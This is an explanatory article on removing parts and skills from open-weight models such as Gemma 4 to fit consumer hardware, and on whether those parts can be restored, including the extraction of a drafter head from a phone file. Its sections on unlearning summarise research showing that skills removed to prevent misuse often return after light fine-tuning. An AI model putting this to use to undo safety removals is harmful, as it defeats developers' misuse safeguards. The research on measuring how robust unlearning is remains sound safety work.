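# Removing features from AI models so they run on consumer hardware, and whether the features can be restored

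## How a model runs on a laptop or phone, and what can be taken out of it

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone can download those of an open-weight model. Many people run such models on their own laptops, phones and gaming graphics cards to keep their data private, work offline or avoid paying for a server. The models are usually too large for these devices as trained, so developers and users leave off a component, delete layers, store each weight in fewer bits or switch a function off. Some developers also remove skills to prevent their misuse. How much of a removed function survives in the downloaded file varies, and this largely determines whether someone who has only that file can restore the function.

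### Weights, tokens, layers and the cache

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it uses to predict the next token from the ones before it. Training sets the weights, which are arranged in successive layers and stay fixed while the model runs. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 31B, a current open-weight model, lists 30.7 billion parameters, 60 layers and a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. To write a reply, the computer converts each token of the text so far into a list of numbers, passes the lists through all the layers and calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the layers again to produce the next.

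Each layer combines two operations. Attention draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. For attention, the computer needs two lists per layer for every earlier token, a key and a value. Computing them afresh for each new token would be wasteful, so it keeps them in memory, in what engineers call the key-value (KV) cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size at 16-bit precision:

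cache size in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2

The first 2 stands for the key and the value, and the last 2 for the two bytes each number takes up. The heads are parallel copies of the attention operation. Llama 3 8B, an older model from Meta with 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, needs about 131 kilobytes of cache per token. A text of 4,096 tokens therefore needs 537 MB, and one of about 131,000 tokens needs 17.2 GB, which is more than the 16 GB the weights take up. Gemma 4 31B keeps its cache smaller, mainly because five of every six layers attend to only the latest 1,024 tokens.

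The processor can handle all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so each weight it fetches from memory serves many tokens at once. It has to generate a reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the last, and it fetches the weights again for every token, which makes generation much slower. According to Google's *Gemma 4* developer page, the smallest model in the family (E2B) processes 3,808 prompt tokens a second on the graphics processor of a Samsung S26 Ultra phone and generates 52.

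### Memory and speed

Two formulas cover most of what follows:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

top speed in tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from memory. The GeForce RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, has 24 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,008 GB per second, according to its maker, NVIDIA. For Gemma 4 31B, the bare formula can be compared with two sets of sizes from Google, one in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) and one in Google's developer documentation. The speeds below use the technical report's sizes and leave out the cache.

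| Precision | Parameters × bytes | Google DeepMind, technical report | Google, documentation | Fits in 24 GB? | Top speed at 1,008 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (2 bytes) | 61.4 GB | 64.0 GB | 69.9 GB | No | 16 tokens/s, if it fitted |
| 4 bits (½ byte) | 15.4 GB | 19.2 GB | 17.5 GB | Yes | 52 tokens/s |

The documentation adds 20% for other things the computer has to load. It also seems to include the image-processing part and to count in binary gigabytes, since this calculation gives almost exactly 69.9 for 31.25 billion parameters. The technical report counts text use only. Its 4-bit figure is higher than the formula alone gives, at least partly because the format stores a scaling factor with each block of weights. A cache for 32,000 tokens adds 1.1 GB, for a total of 20.3 GB, so the 4-bit model fits on the card with less than 4 GB to spare. At the full context of 256,000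 tokens, the cache could grow to nearly 9 GB, and the model and cache together would not fit.

Arithmetic takes up little of the time needed to generate a token. Each weight takes part in two operations per token (*LazyWeights*, 2026), so Gemma 4 31B needs about 61 billion operations. The RTX 4090 can perform 165 trillion a second at 16-bit precision and would finish in 0.4 milliseconds. Reading the 19.2 GB of weights from memory takes 19 milliseconds, about fifty times as long. A faster processor with the same memory would therefore add almost no speed, while storing the weights in fewer bytes raises the speed nearly in proportion.

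When the weights do not fit, the computer must fetch the remainder from slower storage for every token, and that transfer limits how fast the model runs. Of the 64 GB of weights at 16 bits, at least 40 GB would not fit on the card. Reading 40 GB from a drive that delivers, say, 5 GB per second would take eight seconds per token.

The speed formula gives an upper limit, and fast hardware falls well short of it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA data-center cards. The card with the slowest memory, at 300 GB per second, reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the fastest, at 3,350 GB per second, reached only 27%. Google likewise reports that E2B writes 143 tokens a second on an RTX 4090 and 160 on a MacBook Pro with an M4 chip, even though the MacBook's memory is slower. The formula is therefore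 most reliable for phones and modest laptops. Phones have less than 10 GB of memory, which the model shares with everything else on the device, and a bandwidth of tens to perhaps a hundred GB per second. Patel and Singh calculate that a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, can write at most about 19 tokens a second on a phone with a bandwidth of 77 GB per second.

For some models, the two formulas use different parameter counts. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion per token. All 25.2 billion have to be in memory because the router may pick any expert for the next token, but the processor reads only the active ones. At 4 bits, the model takes up 16.2 GB and the processor reads 2.8 GB per token. It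 therefore needs nearly as much memory as the 31B model, but its speed ceiling is almost seven times as high.

### Five kinds of removal

The simplest kind of removal is to leave out a separate part that has its own weights and its own job. For example, the vision encoder of Gemma 4 31B, which converts images into lists of numbers that the layers can process, has about 550 million parameters. Google's phone version of E2B takes 1.1 GB, while a text-only version takes 0.84 GB but cannot handle pictures or sound. Other parts affect only speed. A multi-token prediction (MTP) head is a small added network that guesses the next several tokens so that the main model can check them together, reading its weights only once. Without the head, the model writes the same text more slowly. The next section covers the MTP heads missing from the Gemma 4 release.

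A function can also be turned off without removing its weights. Gemma 4, for example, has a thinking mode in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. A marker at the start of the instructions turns this mode on, and deleting the marker turns it off. The model file stays the same size. With the mode off, the model answers faster because it generates fewer tokens, but it is somewhat less accurate on hard math and programming problems.

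Pruning deletes layers, experts or single weights from a trained model. The layers of Gemma 4 31B average a little under half a billion parameters, so deleting ten of the sixty would save almost 10 GB at 16 bits per parameter and reduce the data read from memory for each token by the same amount. Deleting experts saves memory but little time if the router still picks as many per token as before. Deleting single weights is harder to benefit from unless the deletions follow a regular pattern, because ordinary hardware has trouble skipping scattered gaps.

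Quantization keeps every weight but rounds it to one of a small set of values. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Many different weights are therefore stored as the same value, and the file doesn't record what the originals were. Developers can reduce the loss of quality by simulating the rounding during training, so that the weights adapt to it. Google offers versions of Gemma 4 made this way.

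In the fifth kind, unlearning, the developer trains the finished model further until it fails at a chosen skill or no longer gives out chosen knowledge, while keeping the rest of its performance as close as possible to what it was. The number of weights does not change, so unlearning saves neither memory nor time. Its aim is usually to prevent misuse, so whether the removal can be reversed matters most for this kind.

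The five differ in two ways. The first is whether they affect the model's capabilities, meaning the tasks it can perform, or only its speed and memory use. Removing a prediction head only slows the model, removing a vision encoder takes away a capability, and pruning and quantization are meant to reduce size but may also damage capabilities. The second is whether the information is gone from the file or only hidden in it. Deleted layers and rounded-off digits are gone, while the thinking mode is hidden. Unlearning is meant to delete information, but the evidence so far mostly suggests that it only hides it. In Proud and Fram (2026), *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, for example, eight training examples were enough to regain at least half of a lost programming skill.

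### Three ways back

Anyone who has a missing part in another file can reattach it. If the part matches the model, the result is exact and no training is needed. A vision encoder has to produce lists of numbers in the form that the model's layers learned to use. The Gemma 4 prediction head depends even more closely on the main model because it uses that model's internal values and KV cache. A head made for one version may therefore guess badly for a retrained version.

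Deleted layers call for repair training, a short run of fine-tuning that papers also call healing or recovery. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a comparatively small amount of data. It requires far more memory than running the model, because the computer also has to hold a correction for each weight it trains and, with the usual methods, two running averages of past corrections. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this burden. It leaves the original weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the computer adds to it:

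W′ = W + BA

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 16, that means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%.

Repair training often uses distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. If the teacher is the intact original, its probabilities for every possible next token guide the pruned student more closely than plain text would, but this requires access to the original.

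The remaining way to restore a feature is to undo its suppression. For the thinking mode, this means putting the marker back. For a skill that a developer has trained away, it usually means fine-tuning again, on examples of the skill or even on something else. This can be identical to repair training, including the data and the number of steps. They differ in whether the recovered skill comes from the old weights or the new examples, and you can't tell which from the final score.

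### Telling restoration from fresh learning

To test whether a model still holds a removed skill, experimenters compare it with a control model that never had the skill but is otherwise as similar as possible. They give both models the same training and measure how much data each needs to reach a given score. If the modified model needs much less than the control, the training is restoring something that its weights still held. If both need about the same amount, the training taught the skill from scratch.

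Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a clean version of the comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically and the bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean. But when both models were given the same further training on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster. A third model, trained from random weights on the same outputs, was about as slow as the control. Distillation into a fresh model had copied the visible behavior without the hidden skill, so the technique used for repair can also make a removal last.

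The gap can be measured by dividing the number of tokens the control needs to learn the skill by the number the modified model needs to relearn it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured this ratio in small chess models for the skill of making a legal move when in check. Some models had learned the skill and then lost it, either through unlearning or because the training signal for it had stopped. The controls had never received that signal. When both started from the same score on the skill and were equally accurate on the rest of the game, the controls needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens. The ratio was 4 to 11 for a skill in writing chemical formulas as text. It was only 0.8 to 2.7 for a point of English grammar, but in that case the removal had never reduced the skill to the controls' level.

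Quick recovery on its own is weak evidence of restoration, because controls can also learn quickly. The most advanced chess controls learned the skill with less than 1% of the tokens that a model starting from nothing needed, or 3 to 7.5% including a warm-up phase. They had already learned much of it from the rest of the game. Even models trained only on games without checks ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in about two thirds of cases, nearly as often as fully trained models. A scrambled task cannot replace the control either. When Marosi and Antal taught the controls an equally difficult rule with the moves shuffled, the controls needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as they did for the true rule. Comparing only these two tasks would therefore show a large advantage for the true rule even in a model that had never had the skill.

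A stricter variant trains both models on material that does not teach the skill. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) states that a model retrained without the data in question should not recover it from harmless fine-tuning, whereas an unlearned model tends to. The chess experiments are consistent with this. Within 12 steps of training that gave no signal on replies to check, models unlearned by gradient ascent, a common method, were again putting 81 to 91% of the relevant probability on legal replies. The controls moved by less than 3 percentage points, so new learning can hardly explain the recovery.

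A proper control for a large model such as Gemma 4 31B would be a second model of the same size, trained from the start without the skill, but few people outside the largest companies could pay for one. Claims that someone has "restored" a function in a model of this size therefore often rest on scores from before and after further training, which don't show how much of the function that training added.

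### What the developer can undo and what an outsider can

The developer can reverse all five removals by going back to an earlier file, if it kept the intact weights. An outsider with only a single release file can switch the thinking mode back on in seconds. A skill the developer trained away may return after modest fine-tuning, and LoRA is often enough. In the chess experiments, training only small added matrices or one upper layer took 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as training every weight, but still far fewer than training from scratch. After pruning, the outsider can train the remaining layers to make up for the missing ones, which may restore the scores but not the deleted weights. The outsider cannot compute the digits lost in rounding from the rounded file, or a missing encoder from the layers it used to feed.

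Whether an outsider can get the full-precision model then depends on what else the developer has published. Google offers Gemma 4 at both 16 and 4 bits, along with the unrounded weights from its rounding-aware training and the matching prediction heads. Someone with the 4-bit file of the 31B model can download the 16-bit version instead of reconstructing it, though running it takes 64 GB of memory. If a developer publishes only the 4-bit file, outsiders have no higher-precision version to download.

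## Prediction heads left out of the Gemma 4 release

Google released Gemma 4 in early April 2026. The weights it put on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, lacked the multi-token prediction (MTP) head that Google had trained with them, but the files it made for phones included the head. Within about a month, outsiders had recovered a copy with rounded weights from a phone file, and Google had published prediction heads for all four models.

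### How a model checks several tokens at once

The technique that uses such a head is called speculative decoding, and the network that makes the guesses is called the drafter. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced the technique to use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. During a reply, the processor normally applies the weights it has fetched to only one token, because the next ones haven't been generated yet. The main model can check the drafter's guesses in the same pass with little extra time.

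Grootendorst, in *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4*, illustrates this with the proverb "Actions speak louder than words". Suppose the model has written "Actions speak". One cycle then runs as follows:

1. The drafter proposes a token, adds it to the text and repeats this until it has, say, three: "louder", "than" and "pens".
2. The main model processes the three drafted tokens together, as it would a prompt, and calculates its own probabilities for each position.
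3. The computer goes through the draft from left to right and keeps tokens until one fails the check. Here it keeps "louder" and "than" and discards "pens".
4. The main model's probabilities for the failed position provide a replacement, "words". If the whole draft had passed, they would have provided one more token after it.

This cycle yields three tokens for one pass through the main model. A cycle still yields one token if its first guess fails, so the main model never needs more passes than it would without a drafter.

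The check also ensures that the drafter doesn't influence what the model writes. When the model always picks the most likely token, the computer keeps a drafted token only if the main model would have picked it. Usually, though, the computer picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, which requires a more careful rule. Call the main model's probability for a token p and the drafter's q. The computer keeps the drafted token if q is no greater than p, and otherwise keeps it with probability p ÷ q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is greater than q, with probability proportional to p − q.

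In a case with only two possible tokens, the main model might give "louder" a probability of 0.6 and "softly" 0.4, while the drafter gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The drafter proposes "louder" 80% of the time, and the computer keeps it in three quarters of those cases (0.6 ÷ 0.8), or 60% of all cases. In another 20% of all cases, the computer rejects "louder" and writes "softly", the only token to which the drafter gave a lower probability than the main model did. The drafter proposes "softly" in the remaining 20%, and the computer always keeps it. The result is "louder" 60% of the time and "softly" 40%, exactly as with the main model alone.

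The general proof by Leviathan and colleagues follows the same steps. The probability that the drafter proposes a token and the computer keeps it is the smaller of p and q. The tokens that replace rejected guesses add whatever probability is missing to reach p. This holds for any drafter, though a worse one has more of its guesses rejected. In practice, processors round intermediate results slightly differently when they handle several tokens together, so the model may occasionally choose the other token in a near tie.

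### What a cycle yields and what it costs

The acceptance rate, a, is the probability that a drafted token passes the check. It was 0.8 in the example with two tokens. If a is the same at every position and the drafter proposes k tokens, the first token passes with probability a, the first two with a², and so on. Adding these to the one token that every cycle yields gives

expected tokens per cycle = 1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

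With a = 0.35 and one drafted token, a cycle yields 1.35 tokens on average. With a = 0.8 and three drafted tokens, it yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 2.95. Each additional drafted token adds less to the average, because it counts only if all those before it have passed. Even an endless draft would yield an average of no more than 1 ÷ (1 − a) tokens, which is 1.54 for a = 0.35 and 5 for a = 0.8.

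The speedup is smaller than the number of tokens, since drafting takes time too. If one run of the drafter takes a fraction c of the time of one pass through the main model, then

speedup = expected tokens per cycle ÷ (1 + kc)

The drafter for Gemma 4 31B has 500 million parameters, about 1.6% as many as the main model. If its running time is proportional to its size, drafting three tokens at a time with an acceptance rate of 0.8 makes generation about 2.8 times as fast.

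A larger drafter predicts more accurately but takes longer to run, and the extra time can easily outweigh the gain in accuracy. Leviathan and colleagues tested this on a translation model with 11 billion parameters. A drafter with 77 million parameters had an acceptance rate of 0.75 and made the model 3.4 times as fast. A drafter with 800 million parameters had an acceptance rate of 0.82 but made the model only 1.7 times as fast.

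The formula also assumes that checking several tokens takes no longer than generating one. This assumption fails when the processor has little spare capacity, because it has to do the arithmetic for every drafted token, including those it then discards.

### Gemma 4's drafter

Any small model with the same vocabulary can serve as a drafter, but an independent one has to read the whole prompt and build its own KV cache. Google designed Gemma 4's drafters to reuse the main model's work. A drafter takes the output of the main model's last layer, joins it to the list of numbers that represents the latest token, and compresses the result. For the smallest model, E2B, this reduces 3,072 numbers to 256. The drafter then passes the compressed numbers through four small layers, which use the keys and values in the main model's cache instead of computing their own. For the second and later tokens of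 a draft, it uses its own output in place of the main model's.

Google calls this part both a head and a drafter. According to Google DeepMind, it has 76 or 77 million parameters in the two phone models, E2B and E4B, and 430 to 500 million in the 26B and 31B models. In the phone models, most of these parameters (67 million) belong to the final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary and uses 256 numbers for each of the 262,144 tokens. Google therefore groups similar tokens into clusters, and the drafter scores only the 4,096 tokens in the most likely clusters, with a similar acceptance rate.

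### How users discovered the omission

Google distributes the phone versions of Gemma 4 in the format of LiteRT, its software for running models on small devices. Soon after the release, a user opened a Hugging Face discussion titled *Gemma 4 MTP*, writing that the LiteRT file for E4B seemed to contain multi-token prediction but that the published source code did not mention it. Comparing the model's answers would not have revealed the prediction head, because the answers are the same with or without it.

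A Google representative confirmed that the difference was intentional. The representative said Google had left out the heads so that the model would stay compatible with Transformers, Hugging Face's software for running models, and behave the same everywhere. The representative described MTP as an optimization for particular software, not part of the public model, and referred people who wanted it on their devices to the LiteRT files.

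One user replied that including the heads would probably cause no problems for software that didn't support them. Critics elsewhere focused on the effect on ordinary hardware. *Gemma 4 Was Released Without MTP Data*, a post on the blog of the software vendor FlowHunt, argued that Google's own software got the fast version while everyone using other programs, such as vLLM or llama.cpp, got the slow one. People who run models on consumer cards mostly use such programs. The complaint is technically sound, since speculative decoding makes up for slow memory, but FlowHunt's main example overstates the effect. It compares Gemma 4 26B A4B, at 11 tokens a second on a gaming card with 16 GB of memory, with a similar model from Alibaba's Qwen family at more than 60. A drafter could not have made up a more than fivefold difference in speed, and it turned out to help this Gemma model less than the others.

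Compatibility did take work. When Google published separate drafters in May, only Transformers could run them on the first day, though developers had already submitted code for vLLM. A variant of llama.cpp added support on 10 May, but the standard version still lacked it after that date. Compatibility is a less convincing reason for withholding the heads altogether, because in April Google could have offered them as an optional second download, as it eventually did.

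### Recovering the head from a phone file

The user who had started the discussion then asked for volunteers to extract the head from the LiteRT file. In *gemma-4-E4B-mtp-drafter*, lainlives describes one of the results. The 3.5 GB file for E4B contained ten separate networks, and the drafter took up only 43 MB. It had 78 million parameters in 42 tensors, or arrays of weights. The extraction program, which lainlives built with the help of AI models, converted the rounded weights back into ordinary decimal numbers and saved them in a format that other software can read. A second developer independently extracted the same drafter and got it to run.

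The file contains the weights but no ordinary code showing how to combine them, so lainlives worked this out from the shapes of the arrays, the file's list of operations and the source code of Google's phone software. Small mistakes had large effects. Most language models divide their attention scores by a fixed number, but Gemma 4 does not. Adding this step reduced the overlap between the drafter's top five predictions and the main model's from about 80% to 20%. The file also wrongly listed rounding information for some weights that Google had never rounded, which caused an early version of the conversion to set them to zero.

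With these errors fixed, lainlives ran the drafter alongside the 16-bit version of E4B from Hugging Face. When the drafter proposed one token per cycle, the main model accepted it 35% of the time. Longer drafts hardly helped. The main model accepted 22% of the tokens in two-token drafts and 14% in three-token drafts. This works out to about 0.44 and 0.42 accepted tokens per cycle, compared with 0.35 for one-token drafts, so drafting a third token added nothing.

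A cycle with one drafted token therefore yielded 1.35 tokens on average. This should have made the model up to 35% faster, but it ran at about 0.7 times its normal speed because the simple Python program controlling the process ran the main model at least twice per cycle, once to check the draft and once to update its internal state. Two passes for 1.35 tokens is 0.675 tokens per pass. Programs such as vLLM need only one pass per cycle, and lainlives expected a speedup with them but had not yet measured one.

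The drafter might also be useful in programs that have the main model check several alternatives for the same position at once. The overlap in the top five guesses was about 80%. If the main model's choice was among the drafter's top five 80% of the time, checking all five would yield up to 1.8 tokens per cycle instead of 1.35, but would require more arithmetic.

lainlives attributes the low acceptance rate to rounding. Google had stored the phone drafter's weights in 4 and 8 bits, so the extracted copy can be no more precise than that. lainlives calls 35% the expected ceiling for such weights and estimates that the full-precision head would reach 80% or more, but had no full-precision head to test.

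Rounding does limit the acceptance rate, but the limit is probably higher than 35%. InfoQ's *Google LiteRT-LM Speeds up Local Inference up to 2.2x with Gemma 4* (2026) reports that Google later measured a speedup of 2.2 for E4B in its phone software. By the formula above, that speedup requires an acceptance rate of at least 55%, however long the drafts. Unless Google had changed the drafter in the meantime or ran it at higher precision, the rounded weights can do better than they did in lainlives's test. The extracted copy may have done worse there because it was paired with a 16-bit main model instead of the rounded one it came with, or because the reconstruction still contained an error.

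### The official drafters

On 5 May 2026, Google released drafters for E2B, E4B, 26B A4B and 31B as separate downloads under the same open license as the models. People had by then downloaded Gemma 4 more than 60 million times. In its announcement, Google's *Accelerating Gemma 4*, the company promised up to three times the speed with no loss of quality. The gain varies a good deal with the model and the device:

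| Model | Device or software | Speedup | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Pixel phone | 2.8 | *Google's Gemma 4 AI models get 3x speed boost* (2026) |
| E4B | Pixel phone | 3.1 | *Google's Gemma 4 AI models get 3x speed boost* |
| E2B | Google's LiteRT-LM software | 1.6 | InfoQ |
| E4B | Google's LiteRT-LM software | 2.2 | InfoQ |
| 31B | Apple M4 | 2.5 | *Google's Gemma 4 AI models get 3x speed boost* |
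| 26B A4B | Apple chips, 4 to 8 requests at once | up to 2.2 | Google |

Google made all of these measurements itself. Its two sets of phone figures for E2B differ by almost a factor of two, probably because it used different phones, software or prompts.

Google reports that drafting gives up to 1.5 times the speed on a phone's main processor (CPU) and up to 2.2 times on its graphics processor (GPU). It recommends drafting for every task on GPUs, and for E4B on CPUs as well. With E2B on a CPU, it recommends drafting for rewriting, summarizing and programming but warns that open-ended writing may become slightly slower.

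Google's speed measurements on the Samsung S26 Ultra help explain this. When running E2B without a drafter, the phone's GPU processes prompt tokens 73 times as fast as it generates new ones, while the CPU processes them only 12 times as fast. At those rates, checking three drafted tokens adds about 4% to the time of a normal pass on the GPU and 25% on the CPU. The actual increase is probably larger, because processors handle long prompts more efficiently than a few tokens. E2B also gains less than E4B because its drafter is nearly as large as E4B's, but the model itself takes up only about a third as much memory, so drafting takes up a larger share of each cycle. In a summary or a revised program, many words come straight from the prompt and are easy to guess. In open-ended writing, the model rejects more of the drafted tokens, and drafting and checking them may take more time than they save.

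The 26B model has a different problem. Each layer has 128 experts, and the router picks eight of them for each token. The processor has to read the weights of every expert picked for any token in a pass, and different tokens often need different experts. If the router picked at random, a pass that handled four tokens would need about 29 experts per layer instead of eight. The router's actual choices overlap more than random ones would, but the extra reading can still cancel out the gain in speed. Google's *Speed-up Gemma 4 with Multi-Token Prediction* warns that the drafter may not make this model faster for a single user on some hardware. Simultaneous requests share more of the experts, which is why the table shows a gain for four to eight requests, but someone running the model on a laptop usually has only one request at a time.

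Independent tests confirm large speed gains for the 31B model. In *Gemma4 draft models are now available*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user ran a 4-bit version on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work. The drafter raised its speed from 11.4 to 22 tokens a second, and from 11.1 to 17.4 when the model already had 8,192 tokens of text to process. Another user, with a different 4-bit version and seven drafted tokens per cycle, measured about 20 tokens a second on long technical documents, 39 on ordinary questions and 52 on JSON, a rigid data format. Sleeping Robots' *Gemma 4 MTP Assistant* reports a 3.7-fold increase, from 6.2 to 22.9 tokens a second, on a computer with AMD's Strix Halo chip, which has slow memory for a model of this size. The 26B model became 45% faster on the same machine.

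The second forum user also reported that the main model accepted more than 30% of all drafted tokens on the technical documents. This figure covers all seven guesses per cycle, while lainlives's 35% covers only the first. By the formula, the second user's figure corresponds to an acceptance rate of about 0.7 for each token, given that the tokens before it in the draft were accepted. The official drafter's rate on hard text was therefore about twice the extracted drafter's rate in lainlives's test, although the official drafter belongs to a larger model.

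### Whether they are the same heads

The official drafter for E4B closely resembles the one from the phone file. Google DeepMind describes a drafter with 77 million parameters and four layers of width 256, three of which attend to recent tokens and one to the whole text. lainlives found the same arrangement and 78 million parameters in the phone file. The two drafters also connect to the main model in the same way. According to Grootendorst, the official drafter uses the last cache computed for each of the two kinds of attention. In E4B, the last 18 of the 42 layers reuse the caches of earlier layers, so the drafter's caches come from layers 22 and 23, counting from zero. lainlives had identified the same two layers from the phone file.

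Google DeepMind also writes that it trained the drafters "with our models", which suggests that the drafters existed in some form by the April release. lainlives's description differs from the drafters in one detail, because it has a final step that scores the entire vocabulary and mentions no clusters. Google may have added the clusters later, or the phone file may have done this step differently.

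The design is therefore almost certainly the same, but the weights may differ, because Google could have trained the heads further between April and May. Someone could check by rounding the official E4B drafter in the same way as the phone file and comparing the two number by number. Google's announcement and the technical report don't resolve this. It makes little difference to users, because the official drafters come in full precision, fit the published models and work better than the extracted copy.

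### What the omission saved and what could replace the head

Leaving out the heads saved hardly any memory. At 16 bits, the drafter for the 31B model takes up about 1 GB, compared with 64 GB for the model. In the E4B phone file, the drafter accounts for little more than 1% of the total. Running a drafter also requires some working memory. *Gemma 4 MTP vs Qwen 3.6* reports a test on a consumer graphics card in which a 441 MB drafter needed another 528 MB or so, and the longest context that fitted was 32,000 tokens. On a card that the model nearly fills, a user may prefer a longer context to a faster reply. Separate files let the user choose, but people who downloaded the standard weights in April did not have that option.

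Outsiders could recover the original head only because Google had published a second file that contained it. But they didn't need the original to make the model faster, because the main model can check the output of any drafter. They could get the same function by using another small model or training a new head.

A new prediction head can be added to a finished model. Google Research's *Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction* describes adding one to a phone model without changing the model's weights. On tasks such as summarizing notifications, the head correctly predicted nearly two extra tokens per pass. An outsider can do the same with any open-weight model, given enough computing power to run the model over a large amount of text and train the head on the results. lainlives planned to do this for E4B to get around the rounding. The research group Z-Lab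 trained drafters of a different design for the larger Gemma models and reached up to six times the normal speed, according to TechTalks' *Google brings multi-token prediction Gemma 4 LLMs*. The speedup depends heavily on the text. The forum user with the technical documents found that Z-Lab's type of drafter failed from about the second token on, while Google's stayed accurate.

Until May, users of the 26B and 31B models could only use a substitute for the missing prediction heads, because Google had published no phone file for either model from which to extract them. In an earlier test by Sleeping Robots, using the small E2B model as the drafter doubled the speed of the 31B model but slowed the 26B model.

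## Image and audio functions switched off or left out

Leaving out the parts that process pictures and sound changes what a model can do, not just how fast it runs. Anyone can restore these functions in Gemma 4 by downloading Google's original file. Restoring image generation in Chameleon, Meta's 2024 model, was harder because Meta never published a version that could produce pictures, but outsiders did it with half an hour of training.

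### How a language model takes in pictures and sound

Most models that accept pictures or sound have three parts, as Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) explain in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. An encoder, usually trained separately beforehand, turns the picture or recording into lists of numbers. A connecting layer, often a single matrix, converts these lists into the form the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then processes them together with the text.

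In Gemma 4 E2B, the vision encoder has 150 million parameters and the audio encoder has 305 million. The vision encoder divides a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a setting limits the language model to between 70 and 1,120 tokens per picture. The audio encoder works on chunks of 40 milliseconds. Google DeepMind kept the weights of both encoders fixed during the main phase of training, so the rest of the model adapted to them.

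Gemma 4 can only output text. A language model can also output pictures if they are converted into tokens, as text is. An image tokenizer describes each patch of a picture by a list of numbers and replaces that list with the closest entry in a fixed codebook. The entry's number becomes the patch's token. The model can then predict image tokens one after another, as it does words, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. Chameleon works this way. Its vocabulary includes 8,192 image tokens, and each picture is encoded as 1,024 tokens, according to *Thinking with Generated Images* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

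### Text-only builds of Gemma 4

People who only want to chat in text don't need the image and audio encoders, and several users have published versions without them. Principled Intelligence's *Gemma 4 Text-Only* describes the simplest method, which is to load the model in Transformers as a plain language model and save the result. Others wanted smaller downloads for phones. k5p5 made *gemma-4-E2B-it-text-MLX-4bit* for an iPhone chat app, and *gemma 4 E4B it text MLX 4bit* is the next larger model with the same parts removed. ddalcu removed the encoders in *gemma-4-e2b-it-4bit-textonly* after Apple's App Store review flagged the size of an app's download.

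| Model | Original file | Text-only file | Saved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, 16 bits | 10.20 GB | 9.29 GB | 9% | Principled Intelligence |
| E2B, 4 bits | 4.52 GB | 3.55 GB | 21% | k5p5 |
| E2B, 4 bits (different format) | 3.55 GB | 2.5 GB | 30% | ddalcu |
| E4B, 4 bits | 6.57 GB | 5.56 GB | 15% | *gemma 4 E4B it text MLX 4bit* |

Removing the image and audio encoders saves about 1 GB in every case, even when the rest of the model is stored in 4 bits. The 4-bit files apparently keep their encoders at 16 bits, since 455 million parameters at two bytes each come to 0.91 GB. ltpla's *gemma-4-e4b-it-noaudio-8bit* removes only the audio encoder from an 8-bit file, which saves about 610 MB, or two bytes for each of the encoder's 305 million parameters. This version still accepts pictures but fails on audio.

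Rounding the encoders' weights is an alternative to removing the encoders. Google's rounded audio encoder takes up 87 MB, and the vision encoder would need about 150 MB at 8 bits per weight. Together they would take up 0.24 GB, close to the size difference between Google's phone versions with and without the encoders. Rounding therefore saves almost three quarters of the space that removal would, and the model can still process pictures and sound.

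Removing the encoders doesn't speed up text generation, because the processor never reads them while generating text. Whether it saves memory depends on the software. Principled Intelligence measured a 9% reduction in memory use with software that would otherwise load the whole file, but k5p5 points out that text-only programs for Apple devices discard the encoder weights when they load the model. For those programs, removing the encoders only makes the model smaller to download and store.

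The text output stays the same. k5p5 copied the remaining weights byte for byte, and the two versions produced identical outputs on a set of prompts and a 512-token sample when the model always picked the most likely token.

The removed functions are easy to restore if the original model is public. Google DeepMind offers the complete models under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone copy and modify them, and ddalcu refers people who need image or audio functions to the original version. A user could also copy the encoders and connecting layers back into the smaller model, though they may fit less well if someone has fine-tuned that model since the removal. Without a public copy of the encoders, an outsider would have to attach a different encoder and train a new connecting layer, which would give the model a similar but not identical function. Developers can also leave the encoder unchanged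 and prune the language part, which the next section covers.

### A model with no encoder to remove

Gemma 4 12B has no separate image or audio encoders. It multiplies the pixels of each image patch by a single matrix with 35 million parameters, compared with 550 million in the larger models' vision encoder. For sound, it passes the 640 raw measurements in each 40-millisecond chunk through another small matrix. Grace and Kira, in *gemma4-12b-text-backbone*, removed these parts without changing the text output, but this saved only roughly 0.3% of the model's 12 billion or so parameters.

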